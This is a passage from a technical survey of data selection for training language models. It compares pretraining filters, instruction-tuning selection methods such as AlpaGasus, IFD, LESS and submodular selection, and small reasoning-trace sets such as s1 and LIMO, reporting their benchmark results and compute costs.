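Billion-parameter models trained on the filtered data matched the final results of those trained on unfiltered data with up to 46.6% less compute, including the compute used to score the documents. Training the rater took another 58.4% of the compute of one such model, so even at the largest saving a developer would have to train two models to save compute overall. The savings were large on the Pile and a lightly filtered version of C4. They were minor on the standard C4, where on some tests the model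 trained on filtered data never matched the one trained on unfiltered data.

### Can a small model choose text for a large one?

Most of these methods rely on small models to choose text for larger ones. DsDm used proxies a tenth the size of its largest target model, and DataRater's language models were less than half the size of the largest ones the team tested. When developers compare whole datasets in small trial runs, they similarly assume that the results will hold for larger models.

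Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this assumption by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset for a billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. This is a useful shortcut, because each small model needs only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter one. But 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 comparisons were wrong. Many of these mistakes may matter little, because several of the datasets are close variants of each other. Even retraining a billion-parameter model on the same data with a different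 random start could shift its accuracy by a couple of points.

Small models also predict results on some benchmarks better than on others. Models with 100,000 times less compute than the target gave useful predictions for the easier ARC questions, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hard to predict even with models close to full size. Part of the difficulty is that a small model may at first get a question wrong even as the probability it gives the right answer steadily rises. When Magnusson and colleagues measured that probability instead of accuracy, predictions for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests were over 80% correct with 0.01% of the target model's compute.

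Another approach is to train models of several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate the trend. The team tried eight versions of this, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than comparing models of a single size.

DataDecide supports using small models to choose between datasets for a billion-parameter model. It is weaker evidence about much larger models or about scores for individual documents. BETR's results show one way that testing on small models could lead to the wrong filter. A developer who tested filters at 10^20 training operations would keep 3% of the pool, but a model trained with 10^23 might do best with 30%. Calian and colleagues, however, found that the best share of text to discard stayed the same for models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters. They judged their models by loss on the original dataset instead of benchmark accuracy, which may explain the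 difference.

### Better models or only better scores?

Selecting text for a benchmark could raise the score without making the model more capable in general. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, close to chance. One trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU.

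Even a mix of benchmarks can be too narrow. The BETR team trained models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same pool, then tested them on the ten standard benchmarks and 39 others.

| Filter | Average on ten standard benchmarks | Average on 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Compared with using DCLM's classifier, choosing text to target the ten benchmarks raised the average score on them by 1.7 points but lowered the average on the others by 2.1. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain, since removing text that overlapped with them changed the average by only 0.2 points in shorter runs.

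The team replies that developers already tune their filters to benchmarks by trial and error, and that the remedy is to aim at many different tasks. As the team increased the number of benchmarks BETR targeted, accuracy on ten held-out benchmarks stayed flat up to about five targets and then rose steadily. With all 39 as targets, the model scored higher on those ten than the 63.3% averaged by a model trained on unfiltered text.

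But it was only 0.2 points ahead of DCLM's classifier, and 0.7 points ahead on the Nemotron-CC pool. Most of BETR's advantage over that classifier therefore came from knowing which tests the model would face. That is useful to a developer who wants a model for a specific purpose, but less so to one who can't predict what users will ask. The team also didn't check whether any of these differences would remain after instruction tuning.

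## How are examples for instruction tuning chosen automatically?

Pools for instruction tuning range from a few thousand to a few million request-answer pairs, few enough for a developer to run a large model on every pair. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *From Quantity to Quality* that a pretrained model already has most of its knowledge and mainly needs to learn to follow instructions. One more factual question, such as one about the capital of Peru, therefore adds little. Leaving out a whole kind of request may do more harm, so the chosen examples have to cover many tasks.

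### Grades from a stronger model

Alpaca is a popular set of 52,002 examples with answers written by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Many of the answers are wrong or irrelevant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples with a grade of at least 4.5. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples for the same number of epochs as on the full set.

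GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 730 test requests. The team showed it each pair of answers in both orders, because such judges tend to favour answers in one position. Models trained on the selected examples beat those trained on all of Alpaca and those trained on 9,229 random examples. The grader and the judge both came from OpenAI and might share preferences. But three people who compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 requests also favoured the one trained on the selected examples, which had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses against the one trained on the full set.

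The benchmark results for the 7-billion-parameter models are less clear:

| Benchmark | 9,229 random | 9,229 selected | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On MMLU, selection recovered only about half of the drop in score from using the smaller set. On HumanEval, its lead over random selection was about one problem out of 164.

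The filter also removed a disproportionate share of coding examples, keeping 85 of 718 (12%) compared with 18% of all examples. The smaller model showed no advantage on coding requests. The method grades each example separately, so it can't keep tasks in balance.

### Instruction-following difficulty

Li and colleagues use the model's own losses instead of an outside grader. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), is

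IFD = loss on the answer given the request / loss on the answer alone

A low value means that the request makes the answer much easier to predict, so the model can probably follow that kind of instruction already. A value above 1 means that the request makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together. Three invented examples show how the score works:

| Request | Answer | Loss alone | Loss given request | IFD | Decision |
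|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence | The same sentence | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.10 | Leave out as too easy |
| Explain why bread rises | A paragraph on yeast | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | Keep |
| Translate "good morning" | A paragraph on tax | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 | Leave out as mismatched |

The team first sorts the requests into 100 clusters by meaning, takes ten examples from each, and trains the model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch. They then use this model to score the whole pool, discard examples that score above 1, and keep the highest-scoring ones that remain.

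A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 5% of Alpaca beat the one trained on all of it, according to GPT-4. Human judges also preferred it, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. Models trained on random subsets of 5 to 15% did worse than the one trained on the full set, and models trained on examples with low IFD did worst. On WizardLM, a collection with more complex requests, human judges rated the model trained on a 10% subset close to even with the full-data model, with 37 wins and 31 losses. Training on the subset lowered MMLU scores in both cases, from 41.7% to 36.5% with Alpaca and from 37.8% to 33.1% with WizardLM.

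The score has several variants. *T-SHIRT* (2025) computes it over selected tokens only, because an example can have a high average without a high score on those tokens. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) divides perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse the order of two examples. If one answer's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and another's from 3.2 to 2.4, the loss ratios are 0.5 and 0.75, but the perplexity ratios are 0.61 and 0.45.

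### Complexity, quality and diversity

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduced DEITA, which selects examples by complexity, quality and diversity. One small model scores the complexity of each request, and another scores the quality of the answer. Both approximate the scores that larger commercial models would give. DEITA then goes through the candidates and applies a diversity rule as it selects.

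Han and Huang's own method uses a rule of this kind. It goes through the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and adds each one only if its similarity to every example already chosen is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the top three candidates are a pasta recipe, a second pasta recipe with a similarity of 0.95 to the first, and a letter to a landlord. The program keeps the first recipe and the letter.

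According to *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, models trained on DEITA's selections matched or beat the best open models trained on ten times as many examples. Models from different teams can differ in more than their training examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

### Matching gradients to a target task

LESS, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, is for developers who have a particular task in mind and a few examples of it. It applies the gradient estimate of a document's influence to instruction data:

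1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a random part of the pool, saving a copy after each epoch.
2. Compute every example's gradient at each saved copy, and compress it to a list of 8,192 numbers.
3. Score each example by how closely its gradients point in the same direction as those of the target examples, then take the highest scores.

The first step uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it, for example one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together have 131,072 entries. Gradients are then needed only for those entries.

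*Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) says that training on the 5% of examples chosen by LESS matched training on the full pool. In the paper's own runs with Llama 2 7B, LESS scored 50.2% on MMLU with 5% of the pool, compared with 46.5% for random selection and 51.6% for the full pool. With 0.5% of the pool, however, LESS scored 45.2% and random selection 45.0%.

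### Submodular selection

Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to redundancy. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other, and when only a few examples can be selected, each near-copy takes the place of a useful example. To fix this, they score the set as a whole instead of scoring each example separately.

A function f that gives each set a value is submodular if it has diminishing returns. Adding an example x to a small set S must help at least as much as adding it to any larger set T that contains S:

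f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

For a toy set, let the value be the number of different skills covered:

| Example | Skills | Value alone | Gain after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fractions, percentages, averages | 3 | – |
| B | Fractions, percentages, ratios | 3 | 1 |
| C | Letters, summaries | 2 | 2 |

B is worth 3 on its own but only 1 once A is in the set. Choosing the two examples with the highest individual scores gives A and B, which cover four skills. A greedy program, which always adds the example with the largest gain, chooses A and C, which cover five. When adding an example can never lower the value, as in this toy set, greedy selection always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

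In Zhao and colleagues' function, each example contributes its relevance to the target task, measured with gradients much as in LESS, and each pair of similar examples incurs a penalty. The gain from adding x to S is

gain = relevance of x − 2λ × (sum of the similarities between x and the examples in S)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the set already contains A. If B has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity to A of 0.9, its gain is 0.45. If C has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1, its gain is 0.55, so the program picks C. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply to this function, because adding a very redundant example can lower the value.

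The team selected about 1,350 examples, or 0.5% of a pool of roughly 270,000, and added at most ten synthetic ones to fill gaps. For Llama 3 they used a larger pool. The table gives the average score on MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, which has questions in nine languages.

| Model | Random 0.5% | LESS 0.5% | Submodular 0.5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
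| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

The method beat LESS on every benchmark, but it matched training on the full pool only with Mistral. For Llama 2 on MMLU, choosing examples with the submodular function instead of by top individual score raised accuracy from 45.9% to 47.4%, and the synthetic examples raised it to 47.9%.

One submodular function, facility location, did worse than simply taking the examples with the highest individual scores. Facility location rewards a set for having something close to each target example. It had covered the small target set after about ten examples, and its choices after that were practically random.

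### Training on the target first

In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) avoid computing a gradient for each example. They train on the target examples once and see which candidates become easier to predict. If the loss on one candidate falls from 1.80 to 1.62 and on another from 1.80 to 1.79, the first is the better choice. This works because the dot-product estimate is symmetric. If a small training step on candidate x lowers the loss on target example z, an equal step on z lowers the loss on x by about the same amount.

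The team trains a model on 4,096 random candidates and, after each epoch, briefly trains a copy of it on 1,024 target examples. A candidate's score is its average change in loss between the two versions. Short answers have noisier scores and would otherwise be overrepresented, so the team sorts candidates into ten groups by length and takes the same number from each. In the main experiments, half of the final set comes from the top scores and half is random, to keep the set varied.

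They tested the method with Llama 3 8B, choosing up to 8,192 examples from pools of 36,864 drawn from one or more of three collections. They used the same number of training steps for every set size and averaged the results over ten runs. The method gave a lower loss on target examples than random selection in all five set-ups, and a lower loss than LESS in four. Sometimes the gain was as large as that from doubling the number of random examples. They tuned the learning rate on random subsets, which if anything favours random selection. They measured only loss, not whether people would prefer the answers.

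### Testing examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and several recent methods use it in place of training because it takes less compute.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, score each candidate by how far the loss on its answer falls when they put three trusted examples in the prompt. They keep every candidate but weight it in training by rescaling the scores in each batch from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 become weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

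The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on Alpaca, with trusted examples from a corrected version of it. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were closer in meaning to the reference answers, and chose the weighted model over the ordinarily trained one in 71 to 83% of comparisons. On questions from Yahoo Answers, the range was 79 to 85%. Part of this gain may come from the trusted examples, which ordinary training did not use. The weighted model did about as well as RHO-Loss, an older method that trains a second model on the trusted examples, and was chosen over it in 47 to 54% of comparisons.

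Weighting also did better than filtering with the same scores. A model trained on only the top quarter of examples won 49% of comparisons with the model trained on weighted examples, and models trained on the top half or the top tenth won about 40%. The team trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Han and Huang do the reverse and put the candidate in the prompt. For each candidate, they find related but varied and difficult requests from the same pool, then measure how much the candidate lowers the IFD of those requests. They give more weight to reductions on less similar requests. They compared models trained on 10% subsets with models trained on the full set, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The score for each comparison is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score above 1 means the model trained on the subset won more often than it lost.

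| Method | Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral 7B | WizardLM, Llama 3.1 8B | WizardLM, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEITA | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| IFD | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| Han and Huang's method | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.31 |

IFD did almost as well as the new method even though the two criteria favour different examples. On Alpaca-GPT4, which has the same requests as Alpaca but answers from GPT-4, the top 10% by IFD and the top 10% by a simpler version of the new score shared only 10% of their examples, as much as two unrelated rankings would share by chance. Perhaps many different subsets of these pools work about equally well. A random subset of the same size would help settle this, but these comparisons don't include one.

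The team did include a random baseline in a medical test that used 30% of the pool. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama scored 29.5% with random examples, 46.0% with selected ones and 44.2% with the full pool. On the medical part of MMLU, however, it scored higher with the full pool (71.3%) than with the selected examples (65.3%).

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, also use prompts, but they favour candidates whose loss rises when the prompt includes the most similar other example in the pool. They take this as a sign that the model is weak at that kind of request. Trained on 520 Alpaca examples (1% of the set), Llama 2 7B scored 1.13 against the model trained on all of Alpaca. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to candidates whose loss falls, although their prompts contain trusted examples and not just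 similar ones.

### What the scoring costs

The table summarises the main experiments. Jiang and colleagues measured the times given in minutes, all on Alpaca.

| Source | Pool | Examples kept | Base models | Judge or test | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Alpaca | 9,229 | LLaMA 7B and 13B | GPT-4, people, benchmarks | 120 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Alpaca, WizardLM | 5%, 10% | LLaMA 7B | GPT-4, people, benchmarks | 161 minutes |
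| Jiang and colleagues | Alpaca, WizardLM | 1 to 15% | LLaMA 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B | GPT-4, benchmarks | 85 minutes |
| Han and Huang | Alpaca-GPT4, WizardLM | 10% | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | GPT-4.1-mini, benchmarks | Several model runs per candidate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alpaca, Yahoo Answers | All, with weights | Llama 3 3B and 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B | GPT-4o | 1.5% of training time |
| Jain and colleagues | 36,864 mixed examples | Up to 8,192 | Llama 3 8B | Loss on target examples | Short training runs and two passes over the pool per epoch |
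| Zhao and colleagues | About 270,000 mixed examples | About 1,350 | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Benchmarks | About 350 GPU-hours |

Selecting examples can take longer than the training time it saves. Chen and colleagues cut the training time of their smaller model from 80 minutes to 14, but when Jiang and colleagues ran the selection methods, grading the examples took 120 minutes and DEITA took 282. The exception was Superfiltering, which computes IFD with a much smaller model and took 8 minutes. For a single small model, most of these methods are therefore worth using only if they improve the result.

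The same tests also show how much results can depend on the set-up. When Jiang and colleagues used the original IFD method to select 5% of Alpaca, the resulting model scored only 0.85, a loss to the model trained on the full set, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a win. The newer test used Llama 2 instead of LLaMA and only one set of test requests.

Selection saves more compute when the pool is large. Zhao and colleagues spent 304 GPU-hours on the first round of training, which used a random 5% of the pool, then 48 on gradients and 32 on training the final model. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, training on the whole pool would take about 6,000 GPU-hours. But most of the compute goes to the first round, which already produces a usable model. With Llama 2 7B, training on a random 5% gave 46.5% on MMLU, only 1.4 points below training on the final selected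 set. The gradients can be reused for other target tasks, so each new selection takes less than an hour, plus the final training.

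## Do small selected instruction sets beat full sets and random samples?

Much of the interest in small instruction sets goes back to LIMA, a model that Meta researchers and others fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Most tests of instruction selection start from a pool of 50,000 to 200,000 examples. Developers of deployed models often choose hundreds of thousands of examples from pools of millions, and at that scale many of the same methods do no better than random selection.

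### LIMA and the style hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests cover many subjects, but the answers share the style of a helpful assistant.

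For 300 new requests, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, and the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. That comparison doesn't test selection, because LIMA's examples are not a subset of Alpaca and most of its answers were written by people rather than by an older language model, as Alpaca's were.

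Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. When they fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on growing samples of Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's grades for the models' helpfulness stayed flat even as the sample grew 16-fold. They also added 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, which could hardly have taught it much new knowledge, yet its failures in conversation fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

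However, a grade for helpfulness depends a lot on how an answer reads, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether more examples would improve a model's mathematics or programming.

### Random samples from large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods on two large pools. The first, OpenHermes 2.5, has over a million examples from 16 sources. The second contains 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of people's chats with ChatGPT. Each method chose 10,000 examples, which the team compared with five random draws of the same size.

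The comparison included four methods besides LESS and instruction-following difficulty (IFD). SelectIT uses a model's own ratings of the examples, DiverseEvol picks examples unlike those already chosen, ZIP favours text that compresses poorly, and the fourth method picks the examples with the highest loss. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

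| Training examples | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Random (average of five draws) | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
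| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Longest in each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Each of the six methods fell below the random average in at least one column, though ZIP did so by only 0.1 points. None beat the random average by more than 1.5 points, and on OpenHermes the random draws differed from each other by over 2 points. The team found no significant gains, but small ones are still possible, because the significance test pooled scores from very different benchmarks, which makes a small gain hard to detect. LESS was also at a disadvantage, because the team gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead of examples of a target task.

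Random selection does well partly because it preserves the variety of the pool, whereas IFD chose very short requests from OpenHermes, averaging 42 tokens. To test the value of variety, Xia and colleagues grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each. With Llama, this raised the average for highest-loss selection from 47.6 to 52.5. But none of the four methods they modified this way beat the average for random selection on either model.

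The full pool beat the random average in every column, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. The biggest gap came largely from mathematics. Llama solved 55% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, 57% after training on 10,000 random OpenHermes examples and 73% after training on all of OpenHermes. Qwen2 solved 72% before fine-tuning, 83% after training on the random examples and 80% after training on the full pool. A small sample seems to have been enough to bring out a skill Qwen2 already had, while Llama needed many more examples.

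### Larger pools and larger selections

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, varied the size of the pool and the number of examples chosen from it. Their large pool had 5.8 million examples from the sources used for Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, and their small pool was a sample of 200,000 of these. They first trained a separate Llama 2 7B model for each of seven tasks, using 10,000 examples chosen for that task. They then trained a single model on 326,000 examples chosen for all seven tasks together. The table gives average scores.

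| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
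| Similarity, RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD and highest-loss selection did about 3 to 4 points worse with the larger pool than with the smaller one. A method that recognises useful examples should do at least as well with the larger pool, since it contains everything in the smaller one. The two methods probably did worse because choosing 10,000 examples means keeping the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.2% of the large one. Odd examples that happen to suit the scoring formula make up more of the selection at the extreme end of a ranking.

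RDS+, the most successful method, selects examples similar to sample questions from the target tasks, measuring similarity with embeddings from the model the developer intends to train. With 326,000 examples, it beat the mixture that Tülu 2's developers had chosen by hand, which scored 49.5, and came within 0.1 points of the full pool. With over a million, it beat the full pool. All the models trained for two epochs, so training on the selected sets took far fewer steps than training on the full pool.

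About half of RDS+'s lead over plain random selection could come from a better balance of sources. Two sources dominate the pool, and drawing equally from every source raised the random score from 44.5 to 47.5. RDS+ also used sample questions from the tested tasks, which random selection did not. When Ivison and colleagues replaced those with questions from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult chat requests, RDS+ still scored 50.4. But on a newer pool, with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples, RDS+ scored 76.1 with questions from the tested tasks and 67.3 with Arena Hard questions, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection. The evidence for RDS+ is therefore good when the tasks are known, but much weaker for its use as a general measure of quality.

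### Picking the longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a selection rule that needs no model. They took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. GPT-4 judged the resulting model's answers better than those of a model trained on LIMA's examples in 46% of comparisons and worse in 28%. It also preferred the model's answers to those of models trained on all of Alpaca or on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT graded highest.

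The team tried to rule out the possibility that GPT-4 simply favors long answers. They first stopped the other models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. This is a weak control, because a model that has to continue past its natural stopping point may ramble. They then used prompts to make Mistral models write answers of similar length, and GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. Human judges, told to ignore length, also chose it over the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements.

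The advantage isn't always this clear. On Evol-Instruct, which has better examples than Alpaca, the model trained on the longest 1,000 had only a small lead over one trained on the 1,000 that ChatGPT graded highest. With Alpaca and Llama 2 13B, the longest examples scored slightly lower than the full set (5.3 against 5.4) on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. Xia and colleagues chose the longest examples within each cluster and used tests that mostly have right answers. Their selection beat the average score of random samples by 2 to 3 points with Llama 3 but made little difference with Qwen2.

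### Why small sets can look better than they are

Alpaca is an easy dataset to beat. ChatGPT gave most of its 1,000 longest answers a grade of 3.5, well below the 4.5 that Chen and colleagues required for AlpaGasus, yet judges preferred the models trained on either selection to those trained on the full set. In Han and Huang's tests, 10% subsets of Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM also beat the full sets on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, whichever of five methods selected them. Since methods with such different criteria all beat the full set, the gains are more likely to come from weaknesses in the full set, or from longer training on it, than from the accuracy of any one score.

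Most of these comparisons also use the same number of epochs for every set, so the larger set gets more training steps. Chen and colleagues' full-data model had 5.6 times as many steps as their AlpaGasus model. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, training on the full OpenHermes pool took about 100 times as many steps as training on a 10,000-example selection. Extra steps can help a model that still has something to learn from the examples, as Llama did in mathematics, or harm it if the answers are poor. The comparisons therefore mix the effect of the examples with that of longer training.

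The choice of test can reverse a result. In the experiment with 326,000 examples, Ivison and colleagues found that IFD scored higher on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a language model, than Tülu 2's own mixture or RDS+ with questions from the tested tasks. On SQuAD, a reading test, the IFD model scored 17%, compared with 88% for balanced random selection. IFD had the lowest average of any method over all seven tests, but a study that used only AlpacaEval would have ranked it near the top.

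LIMA's examples have given mixed results on tests that don't use a judge. Jha and colleagues found in 2023 that MPT models trained on them did worse than those trained on Alpaca. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 2 7B. LIMA's examples raised its average on four knowledge and reasoning tests from 53.1% to 55.9%, while Alpaca barely changed it.

Many papers also leave out the compute needed to choose the examples. Scoring an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it once. Scoring 5.8 million examples therefore takes about as much compute as training on 970,000 of them for two epochs, if their lengths are similar. That is almost 100 times the compute needed to train on 10,000 selected examples for two epochs. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ made up for the compute used in scoring only when it chose about 326,000 examples or more. Other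 methods are far slower. DiverseEvol took Xia and colleagues five to seven days on eight processors, and they gave up on NUGGETS because it would have needed over 2,000 hours on 40 processors.

### A thousand worked solutions

Developers also fine-tune models on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used a Gemini model to write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. Then they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with longer traces, until they had 1,000.

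Other teams measure difficulty differently. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), for example, treats a question as difficult if a reasoning model and an ordinary model give different answers.

The *s1* team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several versions of their data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH500 (a wider set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The last row shows a DeepSeek model trained on DeepSeek's own examples.

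| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The selected 1,000 did about as well as the full set and took 7 GPU-hours to train on instead of 394. The evidence that selection beats random sampling is weaker. On AIME, the selected set led the random sample by only four of 30 problems. On GPQA, the team's 95% interval for the difference includes zero. On MATH500, the random sample gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement that the selected set did. The intervals are also wide enough that the full set could be better than the selected 1,000. On AIME, it could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

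In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on even fewer examples, 817. It scored 57.1% on AIME, compared with 6.5% for an earlier approach that used about 100 times as many. They argue that a model with enough mathematical knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

Again, the larger set was a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% in the *s1* comparison with no reasoning examples, so a score of 6.5% suggests that the earlier examples were unhelpful or even harmful. The two sets also differed in their problems and solutions as well as in size. Finding the 817 problems took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems, had strong reasoning models attempt the harder ones several times, and kept those that the models usually failed.

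Other results favour large sets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found gains from adding reasoning examples up to about a million. DeepSeek's model, trained on 800,000 examples, beat the *s1* model by over 20 points on AIME. Part of that difference may come from the quality of the traces. Muennighoff and colleagues also list two models trained on 17,000 examples each, with traces from different teachers, that scored 43.3% and 63.3%.

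### Many passes over a few examples

Training on a small set usually takes less compute because it involves fewer steps. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by training every model for 51,200 steps with one example per step, so models with fewer examples went through them more often. They tuned the learning rate for the single pass over the largest set, which if anything favours that set. The table gives average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME.

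| Examples | Epochs | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repetition helped all three models a great deal until they could predict nearly every token of their training examples. After that, Olmo's accuracy levelled off and the Qwen models got worse. The gains from repetition are surprising because in pretraining, repeated text becomes less valuable after a few passes. Loss on held-out traces rose even as test accuracy improved. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LIMA: its answers improved in later epochs while its perplexity on held-out text got worse.

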